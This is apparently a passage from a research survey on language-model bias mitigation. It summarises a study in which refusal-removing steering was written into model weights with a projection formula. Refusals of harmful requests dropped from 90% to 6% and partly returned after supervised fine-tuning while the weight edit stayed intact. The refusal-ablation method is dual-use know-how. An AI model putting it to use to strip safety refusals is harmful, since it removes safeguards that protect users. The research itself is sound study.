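Methods for reducing one bias also need to be tested for their effects on others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse. Earlier work on BiasEdit, one of the weight editors that paper tests, had checked its effect on general performance but not on other biases.

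No study seems to test optimal-transport repair of scores alongside steering, knowledge editing and fine-tuning. Bias in a chatbot's answers is also a different target from demographic parity, so results on one don't apply to the other.

### When the behaviour returns but the edit remains

All these comparisons measure a model right after the intervention. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after further training.

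They built steering into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. If d is the direction for refusal, with length 1, and W is a matrix whose output the model adds to its activations, the edited matrix is

> new W = W − a d d′W,

with a between 0 and 1. At a = 1, the matrix can no longer write anything along d. To make answers shorter, they used a plus sign and a direction for brevity. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data, with supervised training or with reinforcement learning from a reward model.

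| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Length of brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 108 tokens |
| After the edit | 6% | 61 tokens |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 69 tokens |
| After reinforcement learning | 7% | 59 tokens |

Supervised fine-tuning undid an average of 69% of the effect on refusals, although only about 0.1% of its examples were refusals. Reinforcement learning undid 2%. The two used different data, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself preserves more of the effect.

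To see whether training had reversed the edit, they compared how strongly the matrices wrote along d at each stage:

> recovery = (|d′W| after fine-tuning − |d′W| after the edit) / (|d′W| originally − |d′W| after the edit).

A value of 0 means the edit is intact by this measure, and 1 means the old strength is back. The average was 0.004 over all 20 runs, and only 0.010 even in the supervised runs where refusals came back. Across runs, how much the weights recovered had no significant correlation with how much the behaviour recovered (0.23).

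A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model refuses when two internal signals add up to more than 1, and the signals start at 2 and 0. The edit sets the first signal to 0, and the model stops refusing. If fine-tuning then raises the second signal to 1.2, the model refuses again, even though the first is still 0. Glass and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, but they didn't trace the new pathways.

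The weights kept almost the entire edit, but the models lost most of its effect on refusals. A developer who inspected only the edited direction would therefore have wrongly concluded that the edit still worked, so developers need to test the behaviour again after any further training. The study didn't include models fine-tuned to stop refusing or to answer briefly, and it is unclear whether behaviour learned that way would last longer. An operator who steers activations while the model runs can at least recompute the vector after each round of training.
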